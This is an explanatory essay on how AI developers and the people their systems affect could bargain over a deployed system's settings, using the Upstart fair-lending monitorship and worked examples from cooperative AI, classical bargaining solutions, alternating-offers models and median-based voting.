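# Bargaining and trust between AI developers and the people their systems affect

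## Who sets the rules of a deployed AI system, and what cooperative AI proposes

Somebody chooses how each deployed AI system behaves, such as how sure a fraud detector must be before it blocks a card, or which requests a chatbot refuses. The organisation that builds the system usually makes those choices, alone or with the organisation that buys it, and the people the system affects seldom get a say. Cooperative AI, a research field that took shape around 2020, studies how people and machines whose interests partly conflict can reach arrangements that leave all of them better off. From this perspective, a system's maker and the people it affects could bargain over its settings. Whether those people would have good reason to believe the maker's promises is a separate and harder question.

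### A lending model and its limit

Consumer credit is a convenient first case because much of the dispute is about one number. In an invented example, a company builds a model that decides who gets a loan, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Tuned for accuracy alone, the model approves 600 people in the first group and 450 in the second. Fair-lending specialists call the second group's approval rate divided by the first's the adverse impact ratio. Here it is 0.75, and it would be 1 if both groups got loans at the same rate. The company has to decide how far below 1 the ratio may fall.

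Suppose it sets the floor at 0.90. The company could keep the first group's 600 approvals and raise the second group's to 540, giving loans to 90 more people. Those who repay are better off, those who default may end up worse off than if they had been refused, and whoever funds the loans absorbs the losses. If the company wants to keep its total at 1,050 loans, it has to shift approvals to about 552 and 498, so 48 people in the first group lose a loan and 48 in the second gain one. It could also turn away 100 people in the first group, which meets the floor (450 out of 500) but helps nobody. The effects are smaller with a floor of 0.80, which the company could meet by making 30 extra loans or shifting 17 from the first group to the second. The level of the floor therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't by itself determine who bears the burden of meeting it.

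Upstart, an American lending platform, has faced a real version of this choice. Its model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from data about their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study concluding that applicants who had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the study but still talked with the Center, and that December it signed an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. The published agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) appoints the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor to test the model for adverse effects on protected groups and look for fairer versions that predict just as well.

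*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports by the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables acted as close stand-ins for race or sex. It did find a gap in approvals for Black applicants, and it identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including a ratio of 0.90 below which it must search for a fairer model, but it rejected the monitor's position on how much less accurate a fairer model may be.

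The monitor reasoned that nobody knows a model's future accuracy exactly, so it estimated the range in which the current model's performance would probably fall and treated any fairer model within that range as good enough. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible because the lenders and investors who supply its capital are very sensitive to accuracy. The two sides still disagreed when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

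The financial interests are less obvious than that argument suggests. Relman Colfax expected fairer models to bring Upstart direct economic gains, but Upstart's lending and investing partners would also be directly affected, which could in turn hurt Upstart. The monitor could hardly distinguish the fairer model from the existing one on predicting default alone. Differences appeared when it added early repayment, which also affects the cash a loan returns. An applicant who would repay on time therefore has an obvious interest in the fairer model, and much of the resistance plausibly traces back to investors who were not parties to the agreement.

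Upstart is also unusual in having allowed outside scrutiny. The monitor reported that some lenders set internal limits on how much accuracy they will give up for fairness. A firm that tolerates a 5% drop in performance between development data and later checks might apply the same 5% limit to fairer alternatives. American law only loosely constrains these choices. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can break the law without meaning to discriminate if its model disadvantages a protected group and a less discriminatory model would serve the same legitimate business need. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how closely the alternative must match the original model's performance to meet that test, and the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

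For now, a lender that wants to set its limit alone has less to fear from federal regulators than it did when the monitor finished. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other agencies in dropping disparate-impact claims. In October two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three long-standing protections in its fair-lending rules, according to a press release from the group that helps represent them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

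### What the parties could negotiate

An approval gap is one parameter among many, where a parameter means any adjustable choice that fixes how a deployed system behaves (the term here does not cover the numerical weights inside a model). The main kinds look like this in a lending system:

| Kind of parameter | What it fixes | A lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How large or small a measured quantity may get | The lowest acceptable ratio of approval rates |
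| Error weight | How much worse one mistake counts than another | Refusing a person who would have repaid, against lending to one who defaults |
| Refusal rule | When the system must decline to act | No automatic verdict on applicants with very thin credit files |
| Monitoring | Who tests the system, how often, and who sees the results | An outside firm repeats the fairness tests before each update |
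| Human review | Which decisions a person has to check | A loan officer rereads refusals close to the cut-off |
| Rollout date | When a version goes live, and for whom | No release until the search for fairer versions is finished |

The inputs are negotiable too. Before any testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead, with an adjustment that put minority-serving colleges, on average, level with the rest. Negotiating over several parameters also makes agreement easier, since a group that cares most about verification may accept a looser threshold in return for tighter monitoring.

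Upstart is the developer, the organisation that builds the system. The banks that lend through its platform are deployers, the organisations that use it. (A company that builds a model and uses it itself is both.) Loan applicants are affected stakeholders, people whose interests the system affects whether or not they use it. This last category is broad. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws attention to people who influence AI systems and are affected by them without any direct contract, such as the Hollywood writers who struck over AI or the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums in protest over the site's data deals. In lending, past borrowers whose repayment records are used to train a model would be in much the same position.

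### Cooperative AI and its four capabilities

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They define cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They focus mostly on mixed-motive situations, where the parties' interests partly overlap and partly conflict, and they think pure conflict is rare. Even among the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The lending dispute is also a mixed-motive situation. Upstart and the advocates both gain when people who will repay get loans, but they disagree about how much accuracy to risk for that.

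Dafoe and colleagues then name four capabilities that cooperation draws on. The first is **understanding**, the ability to predict the consequences of actions and what the other side believes and wants. The advocates began with a study done from outside the company. The monitor had much fuller access to the model and its data, used a different method, and could say far more about which gaps existed and what trade-offs a fairer version might involve.

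**Communication** gets difficult when interests diverge, because each side may gain by misleading the other. Upstart's claim that a fairer model would sacrifice too much accuracy may well have been sincere, but a company that merely preferred its existing model would have said the same, and an advocacy group can't tell the difference from the claim alone. The paper discusses signals that would not be worth faking, and cryptographic methods that let outsiders use data for a narrow purpose without seeing all of it. The monitorship resembled the second idea without the cryptography, in that a neutral firm examined the system and published what it could. However, when Upstart said near the end that it had developed a better way of searching for fairer models, the monitor did not check the details.

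Even two fully informed parties can fail to cooperate because they lack **commitment**, the ability to make a promise or threat that others will believe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The players can avoid mutual betrayal if one can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does. The lending case had a further complication because Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished analysing it. A promise about that model would have been useless, and the monitor instead recommended a procedure for all later versions. Contracts and reputation are among the things that can back a promise to follow such a procedure.

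**Institutions** are the rules and norms, from informal custom to courts, that make the other three easier. Credit law was one in this case, as long as someone enforced it. The monitorship was another, created by contract for a single company.

### A horizontal problem

Much AI safety research is about making a machine do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" coordination problem, because the human has priority over the machine. Its main concerns are control and alignment. They place cooperative AI mainly on the "horizontal" problem, in which there are several principals and all their preferences should count. That problem involves bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

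Bargaining over a deployed system is horizontal, meaning that it takes place between people, even when only one machine is involved. Upstart's model could do exactly what Upstart intended, and people would still disagree about approvals because they disagree about what the model should do. Similarly, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

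Cooperative AI doesn't fit this problem perfectly, because cooperation benefits those who take part and, as Dafoe and colleagues warn, can harm those left out. A developer, its client banks and its investors may cooperate well with each other in ways that harm applicants. Giving those three groups better bargaining tools would not help applicants and might make the existing arrangement harder to change.

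### Consultation, aggregation and bargaining

The idea that society should negotiate such settings predates the term "cooperative AI". In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) contrasted a pilot supervising an autopilot, where everyone wants the plane to land safely, with systems whose goals people dispute. For driverless cars, society would have to agree on how to divide the safety gains between passengers and pedestrians, and then check that the cars comply. Rahwan called for ways to negotiate stakeholders' values, but several different procedures can be called negotiation.

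In consultation, people are heard and the developer decides. Rahwan and colleagues collected over 30 million decisions from the public on moral dilemmas for driverless cars, but no carmaker was obliged to act on them. Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder that runs from being informed, through consent, to agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. They also cite a review of participatory projects in which many papers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Consultation can still help people form their views, which the other procedures may not do. People often don't know how to weight different errors until they have discussed it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* (2025) cautions against reducing deliberation to a fixed survey of preferences for that reason.

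Aggregation combines people's preferences into a decision by a rule, such as a vote. The affected people hold power only collectively, so anyone who is outvoted is still subject to the outcome. A developer that chooses the rule and decides who votes also keeps a good deal of control. *The Democracy Levels*, the framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), is one attempt to assess how democratic such decisions over AI are.

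Bargaining differs in that each side can withhold agreement. If the affected people refuse, everyone gets what they would have had without a deal. How much a veto helps depends on that fallback, so it helps little when applicants have nowhere else to borrow, and an equal vote might serve them better. Bargaining also leaves open which of many acceptable deals the parties should pick, and theorists have developed several competing solutions to this problem.

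By this standard, the Upstart agreement was partly bargaining. The company needed the advocates' consent to set up the monitorship, and in return they publicly acknowledged its openness. But it could reject the disputed accuracy standard and keep lending, and it did. In the joint announcement, Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the advocates call for more regulation, while Upstart says its own measures achieve the same fairness objectives.

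### The field since 2020

The 2020 paper quickly led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe then worked. The foundation has since funded much of the field and shaped its priorities. Its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, states that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, and generally excludes work on aligning one machine with one person. Bargaining over deployed systems may still fall outside the foundation's focus, which the same page describes as "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI". An agreement between a lender and its applicants about how a model should behave looks more like the latter.

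One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding areas, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, comes closer. It covers tools that improve negotiation and bargaining between groups of people. Its examples are climate change, armed conflict, large-scale democracy and the design of institutions for a society full of AI agents. The last could perhaps stretch to cover a developer's dealings with the public.

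Most attention has moved to AI agents that deal with one another. Hammond and colleagues, who still call cooperative AI an "emerging subfield", sort the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list seven risk factors, one of which is commitment and trust. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners announced a research fund (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). Its four areas are test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents' identity and commitments, and oversight of agent populations. The Foundation's posts from August and September also lean towards this topic, with titles on multi-agent safety incidents and multi-agent governance.

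People who build tools for human cooperation are cautious about them. *Supercooperation* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes a workshop in Seoul in July 2026 where 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy. They agreed most on the forecast that the majority of today's AI tools for cooperation will not survive contact with real politics. Participants also heard survey evidence that people do not trust AI companies, which is awkward for any scheme in which such a company is a bargaining party.

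There is very little direct work on bargaining between developers and the people their systems affect, and what exists is recent. The Upstart monitorship, which grew out of a civil-rights complaint independently of this research programme, is closer to the subject than any of the four areas in the $10 million call.

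## How bargaining theory chooses an agreement

Upstart and the advocacy groups could have signed many agreements that both sides preferred to having none. Bargaining theory is about which of those agreements to pick. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the subject its modern form by reducing a negotiation to the combinations of benefits the parties could reach together and what each would have if they failed to agree.

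### From a negotiation to a set of points

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes how to turn a negotiation into a bargaining problem. An analyst lists every agreement the parties could make and works out what would happen if they made none. The analyst then gives each party a utility for each outcome, a number for how good the outcome is for that party. Each possible agreement becomes a point on a graph, with one party's utility along each axis. The bargaining problem consists of the attainable points and the disagreement point, which marks what each party gets if either refuses to sign.

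The company in the invented lending example approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, an approval gap of 0.15. Suppose this developer negotiates with the applicants over the largest gap its model may produce, anywhere from 0 to 0.20. Let t be the permitted gap divided by 0.20, so that t runs from 0 to 1. The developer's utility is 10√t and the applicants' is 10(1 − t). Without an agreement, the developer doesn't deploy the model and both get 0.

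The square root means that the developer gains most from the first bit of leeway. Going from a gap of 0 to 0.05 adds 5 to its utility, while going from 0.15 to 0.20 adds only 1.34. The applicants lose 2.5 with each 0.05 step. Economists infer such numbers from choices between gambles. This developer would be indifferent between a certain gap of 0.05 and a coin toss between 0.20 and 0, because 5 is halfway between 10 and 0. It is risk-averse, since it would accept a certain 0.05 in place of a gamble that averages 0.10. However, choices between gambles don't fix the size of the unit or the position of zero. Doubling all of the developer's numbers, for example, would leave the preferences they describe unchanged.

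Every value of t is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change can help one party without hurting the other. Any value strictly between 0 and 1 is also better for both than no agreement. Because efficiency and mutual benefit rule out almost no values, the parties need another principle to choose one.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each of whom fully knows the other's preferences. (Upstart's critics were nowhere near that position.) He then asked what properties a reasonable solution should have. In modern terms there are four:

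- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on a point if another attainable point is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of one party's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they would still choose it after some of the other options disappeared.

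People have argued most about the last of these. Nash defended it by arguing that if two people would settle on a certain bargain, they should be willing to promise beforehand to ignore some of the others. That promise reduces the problem to a smaller one and shouldn't change the result.

Only one rule has all four properties. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility without one. This agreement is the Nash bargaining solution.

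The proof starts by setting both disagreement utilities to zero and rescaling so that the point with the largest product lies at (1, 1). No attainable point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a point and (1, 1) could give a product above the maximum of 1. The attainable points therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose upper edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. In that larger set, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1) as the solution. The actual set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is its solution too.

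In the lending case, the product is 100√t(1 − t). It peaks where (1 − t)/(2√t) = √t, which gives 1 − t = 2t, so t = 1/3. There, the permitted gap is about 0.067, the developer gets 5.77 and the applicants get 6.67.

The rule does not require the two gains to be equal. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money, and under the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Bill's units and Jack's units have no common size, so these numbers don't show that Bill gained more than Jack.

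### Three other rules

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms. The rule takes the most each party could get from any agreement the other would accept, then picks the efficient point at which both gain the same fraction of their maximum. In the lending case the maximum is 10 for each side, so the rule requires √t = 1 − t. Writing s for √t gives s² + s − 1 = 0, so s = 0.618 and t = 0.382. The gap is 0.076 and both sides get 6.18.

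The egalitarian rule picks the highest point at which both sides gain the same amount over the disagreement point. Kıbrıs traces it to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Here the rule gives the same answer as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but only because both maximums are 10.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the utilities. The sum 10√t + 10(1 − t) peaks where 1/(2√t) = 1, so t = 1/4 and the gap is 0.05. The developer gets 5 and the applicants get 7.5. The rule does not use the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than with no deal unless the analyst excludes such outcomes beforehand.

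| Rule | What it does | Which of Nash's axioms it gives up | Permitted gap | Developer | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | None | 0.067 | 5.77 | 6.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equalises gains as fractions of each side's maximum | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.076 | 6.18 | 6.18 |
| Egalitarian | Equalises gains | Scale invariance | 0.076 | 6.18 | 6.18 |
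| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of utilities | Scale invariance | 0.050 | 5.00 | 7.50 |

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the strictest answer allows 50 fewer approvals in the second group than in the first, and the loosest allows about 76 fewer. The difference matters to about 26 people, but it is small compared with the 200 that separate the two ends of the scale.

### Why reasonable rules disagree

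Only one rule satisfies all four of Nash's axioms, so anyone who wants a property that rule lacks has to give up an axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted a kind of monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear that leave the other side's maximum unchanged.

Nash's rule lacks this property. Suppose the parties can adopt one of three models, or draw lots between them. Model A gives the developer 10 and the applicants 0, model B gives the developer 0 and the applicants 10, and model C gives 7 to each. Nash's rule picks C. Then an engineer finds model D, which gives the developer 10 and the applicants 6. The product rises from 49 to 60, so Nash's rule switches to D and the applicants drop from 7 to 6, although the discovery took no option away from them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead have the parties draw lots, with a 71% chance of D and a 29%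 chance of B, which is worth an average of 7.14 to each. Under Nash's rule, the people a system affects could therefore have reason to oppose the search for better models. This seems to me a serious objection to using the rule to update an agreement in a case like Upstart's, where much of the monitor's work was searching for better models.

The egalitarian rule gives a stronger guarantee, that no party ever loses when the set of options grows. Its drawback is that it treats the two sides' units as comparable. In some problems it also chooses an agreement where one party could still gain without the other losing anything.

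In the lending case, the developer does best under the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule and the applicants under the utilitarian rule, so an argument about the gap can turn into an argument about the rule. Kıbrıs describes a model of that argument by the economist Eric van Damme, in which each side names a rule. If the two rules conflict, the parties strike out every option that gives someone more than they asked for, apply both rules to what is left, and repeat. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash's. This is a decent argument that shrewd bargainers would choose Nash's rule, but a weaker argument for an arbitrator who wants to know what would be fair.

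Another complaint about all four rules is that they use only the utilities, so two negotiations with the same set of points get the same answer whatever they are about. A gap caused by past discrimination counts the same as a gap in some trivial convenience if the utilities are the same. Theorists call this assumption welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has long drawn criticism.

### Offers and counteroffers

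An axiom describes the result of a negotiation but not the process that leads to it. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, pointed out that one can also find a solution by modelling the negotiation itself. The best-known model of this kind is Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, published in 1982.

Suppose a developer and the residents of a district are dividing the savings from a new heating-control system. The developer proposes a split. If the residents accept, the game ends. If they refuse, they make the next proposal after a delay, and the two sides keep alternating with no deadline until one accepts. Delay makes a share worth less to each party, and a patience factor between 0 and 1 measures how much less. A party with a factor of 0.80 values a share in the next round at 80% of the same share now.

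Let p1 be the developer's patience factor and p2 the residents'. Write x for the share the developer keeps when it proposes and y for the share the residents keep when they do. The residents will accept any offer worth at least as much as refusing and proposing next, so the developer offers them exactly p2·y and keeps x = 1 − p2·y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − p1·x. Substituting one equation into the other gives

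x = (1 − p2) / (1 − p1·p2).

With p1 = 0.95 and p2 = 0.80, the developer keeps 0.20/0.24, or 83%. The residents accept at once because they would gain nothing by waiting. If the residents made the first proposal, the developer would still get 79%, so patience matters far more here than going first. Households with heating bills due this month may well be less patient than a company with other customers.

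When both sides are equally patient, with factor p, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + p). In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates this share as two thirds when p is 0.5, 52.6% when it is 0.9 and 50.25% when it is 0.99. A factor close to 1 can mean very patient people or very short delays between offers. As the delays shrink, the advantage of going first disappears and the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution. Kıbrıs credits this finding to a 1986 paper by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky. A plausible process of haggling thus leads to the agreement that Nash derived from axioms, so the two approaches support each other.

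However, the outcome matches Nash's symmetric rule only if both sides are equally patient. If the developer and the residents exchange offers twice as often, their discount factors per round rise to about 0.975 and 0.894, and the developer's share falls only from 83% to 82%. As the delay between offers approaches zero, the share approaches about 81%. In this limit the parties reach a weighted Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains after each gain is raised to a power representing that side's bargaining strength, here 0.81 for the developer and 0.19 for the residents.

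Those weights would have a large effect in the lending case. For a developer with weight w, the weighted rule gives t = w/(2 − w). Equal weights give t = 1/3, but a weight of 0.81 gives t of about 0.69 and a permitted gap of 0.137, twice the gap under Nash's original rule. Unequal patience therefore matters much more than the choice among the four rules.

Real people don't follow the model closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* describes an experiment in which the two sides had different patience factors. Learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome, and the model that fitted the data best included a tendency to refuse unequal offers. Residents might well turn down a 17% share that they should accept according to the theory, and a developer that expected this would have to offer more.

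### Utilities that nobody can observe

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the developer's utility is 10√t. The formula is invented, and in a real dispute each side would have reason to invent one that favors it. The bargaining rules differ in how much information about utilities they require.

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules need to compare one party's gains with another's, so their answers depend on an arbitrary choice of unit for each party's utility. If an analyst doubles the applicants' utility to 20(1 − t), it still describes the same preferences, but the egalitarian gap rises from 0.076 to 0.122 because the applicants now appear to need much less to match the developer's gain. The utilitarian gap falls from 0.05 to 0.0125 because the applicants' losses now count double.

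Nash's answer stays at 0.067 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky answer at 0.076. (Doubling a party's utility doubles both its gain and its maximum gain, so the ratio between them doesn't change, and Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in listing the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as sensitive to scale.) Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a fundamental division in the theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Measuring utility in money would give lenders and applicants a common unit, but it would give little weight to an applicant who badly needs a loan and can pay almost nothing for better terms.

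Nash's rule avoids comparisons between people, but it still has a measurement problem because it depends on the shape of each utility function. If the developer's utility were 10t instead of 10√t, the Nash gap would be 0.10 instead of 0.067. Both functions rank the possible gaps in the same order and differ only in attitude to risk. As Kıbrıs explains, a more risk-averse party does worse under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so it has a motive to pretend to be less risk-averse.

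Engineers who build automated negotiators still use Nash's solution as a target. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a generative model to propose divisions of utility and steered the last steps of generation towards a larger product of the parties' gains. The model never proposed giving a party less than its fallback. It reached 99% of the Nash benchmark on synthetic problems, but 89% and 54% on two collections of human negotiations. It can work without a full description of the possible deals, but it needs numbers for each side's priorities and fallback, so the objection still applies.

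Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that rankings alone give two parties almost no way to choose an agreement. In a problem where the two utilities always add up to 1 at an efficient agreement, the first party's utility u can be replaced by √u and the second party's utility v by 1 − √(1 − v). Neither change affects how anyone ranks the outcomes, and the new utilities still add up to 1, so the graph of the problem is unchanged. But the agreement that was at (0.25, 0.75) is now at (0.5, 0.5). A rule that uses only rankings must pick a point that this change doesn't move, and the only such points are one side getting everything, the other side getting everything, and no deal.

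### Bargaining by direction

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) proposes a way around the problem. Its mediator works without knowing the parties' utilities, using only each party's ideal outcome and the direction in which that party would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate both by asking whether the party prefers various alternatives to the current proposal, and the party need only answer yes, no or indifferent.

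They first prove that no procedure can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every standard problem from directions alone. In the lending case, for example, a developer with utility 10t and one with utility 10√t both always want a larger gap, so they give the mediator identical answers. But Nash's solution is 0.10 for the first and 0.067 for the second, and a procedure that gets the same answers in both cases can't return two different results.

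Simply adding up the directions doesn't work either. If the current proposal is t = 0.2, the developer pulls up and the applicants pull down with equal force, so the proposal never moves. The same would happen at 0.9. Gupta and colleagues therefore weight each party's pull by its distance from its ideal. They call the method the Direction-based Bargaining Solution, or DiBS, and its update rule is

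new proposal = current proposal + step size × sum over parties of (distance to ideal × preferred direction).

When the proposal is t = 0.2, it is 0.8 below the developer's ideal of 1 and 0.2 above the applicants' ideal of 0. The net pull is 0.6 upwards, so a step size of 0.25 moves the proposal to 0.35. The next net pull is 0.3, which moves it to 0.425. The proposals approach 0.5, which corresponds to a permitted gap of 0.10.

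For convex problems, the resting points of this process are efficient: no small change would help everyone. Under slightly stronger assumptions, no change of any size could help one party without hurting another. The solution treats the parties symmetrically, and it stays the same if a utility function is stretched or bent without altering the order of preferences. If there is only one resting point, the solution also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The proof that the process always settles requires smooth utility functions with a minimum amount of curvature.

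The first experiment placed ten simulated agents on a two-dimensional plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and further from the other group. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky methods, which used the full utilities, and DiBS, which used only directions, all found balanced arrangements. The team then exaggerated one group's utilities by squaring their size while keeping their sign. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky arrangements shifted heavily in that group's favour, but the DiBS arrangement stayed balanced.

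In the second experiment, simulated investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk shared a fund of 5 to 50 stocks. The mediator had to estimate directions from comparisons, using between 1 and 10,000 per investor at each step. More comparisons brought the result closer to what exact directions would have given, and more stocks made the task harder. Even with very few comparisons, the median result improved on the starting portfolio. But a run could take 1,000 steps, so even one comparison per step could mean 1,000 questions for each investor. Few loan applicants would answer that many. An AI system could answer for them if someone had already taught it what they want.

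DiBS only partly answers the measurement objection. It escapes Shapley's result because the mediator sees distances on the scale of the thing the parties are negotiating, as well as their rankings. Its answer therefore depends on how they express that thing. Suppose the first group's approval rate stays at 60%, and the parties negotiate over that rate divided by the second group's rate. The scale runs from 1 (no gap) to 1.5 (a gap of 0.20). The midpoint, 1.25, means 48% approval for the second group and a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.10. Nash's solution would be the same on either scale.

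The method also doesn't account for the fact that the developer gains most from the first few hundredths of leeway. At a gap of 0.10, the developer gets 7.07 and the applicants get 5, which is better for the developer than any of the four classical rules. DiBS protects against exaggerated utilities but not against exaggerated ideals. On a single scale, it settles at the average of the parties' ideals, so anyone whose true ideal lies in the middle can pull the result toward it by claiming an extreme one. Rules based on the median avoid this weakness.

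The DiBS update doesn't use the disagreement point. This does no harm in the lending case, since both sides prefer a gap of 0.10 to having no model. But if the applicants could get a utility of 6 from another lender, they would do better to reject the DiBS agreement, which gives them only 5. A mediator would have to check for such alternatives separately.

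## Negotiating fairness limits, harm weights and accuracy budgets

The Upstart dispute involved both an approval gap and a loss of accuracy, so a rule that picks one value on one scale wouldn't have settled it. *Bargaining Over Bias*, an abstract on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, puts such numbers into a single contract and proposes a negotiation protocol that begins with medians. Few other works treat a developer's fairness settings so directly as negotiable, but the evidence for the protocol comes from a simulation.

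### A contract with three terms

The Fairness Debt Contract is a triple ⟨δ, H, α⟩, where δ is a fairness threshold, H is a harm weight and α is an accuracy budget. The abstract does not specify how to measure these terms, so the lending example that follows is an illustration.

The threshold δ is the largest disparity allowed. If δ is 0.05, a lender that approves 60% of one group must approve at least 55% of the other.

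The error weight H can change which model looks better. Suppose a lender using one model would refuse 40 people who would have repaid and lend to 30 who default, while with another model it would refuse 30 who would have repaid and lend to 50 who default. If all mistakes count equally, the first model is better, with 70 mistakes against 80. If a wrongful refusal counts three times as much as a bad loan, the weighted totals are 150 and 140, and the second model is better.

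The budget α caps how much accuracy the developer gives up to meet the other terms. If the current model predicts correctly 80% of the time and α is two percentage points, a fairer model has to be correct at least 78% of the time. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on a term of this kind.

The parties have to choose which disparity δ limits before they can negotiate its value. They could compare approval rates, approval rates among people who would repay, or the share of approved borrowers who default, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) complain that regulators in Europe and the United States demand fairness without explaining which kind should prevail when two kinds conflict. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, 2020) argues that stakeholders must agree on a compromise between such criteria, after which the system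 optimises its decisions within those limits. The Fairness Debt Contract also states explicitly how much accuracy is to be given up for fairness.

Some researchers doubt that making a model fairer has to make it less accurate. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out that accuracy is always measured against the outcome someone chose to predict, so adjusting a model for fairness need not make its decisions worse. Upstart's case fits this fairly well, since the comparison of its two models depended on whether early repayment counted.

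*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) goes further and describes accuracy and fairness as complements. It covers models whose predictions are right on average overall, and it measures two kinds of unfairness. One is predictions that are too high or too low for one group, and the other is errors that fall more heavily on one group. The weighted sum of the two equals the model's mean squared error times a difference in group shares. If a group makes up 30% of those who repay and 50% of those who default, that difference is 0.20. A model with a mean squared error of 0.15 then has a weighted sum of 0.03, and a model with an error of 0.10 has 0.02. The sum doesn't include the approval gap, so a more accurate model could still have a larger gap. Even so, advocates would be unwise to concede much under α before anyone has searched for a model that is both fairer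 and at least as accurate.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose five people must choose the permitted approval gap, and their ideal values are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.18. The median is 0.05 and the mean is 0.078. If the last person claims to want 0.20, the mean rises to 0.082, but the median stays at 0.05, as it would even if they claimed to want 1.

Anyone whose ideal is above the median can move the median only by reporting a value below it, which pushes the result further from what they want. For example, if the person at 0.10 reported 0.03, the median would fall to 0.04. The reverse is true for people below the median, and the person at the median already has their ideal.

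The argument requires single-peaked preferences, where each person has one ideal value and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black analysed such preferences in 1948. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) recounts that, under this condition, nobody can gain by lying about their ideal if the group adopts the median of the declared ideals, and that this median wins a majority vote against any other value. Here 0.05 beats 0.10 by three votes to two, and 0.04 by the same margin.

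Preferences over fairness limits aren't always single-peaked. A lender might like a very strict limit that it can advertise, or a loose one that requires no new model, but dislike anything in between because it would have to pay for a new model and couldn't advertise the result.

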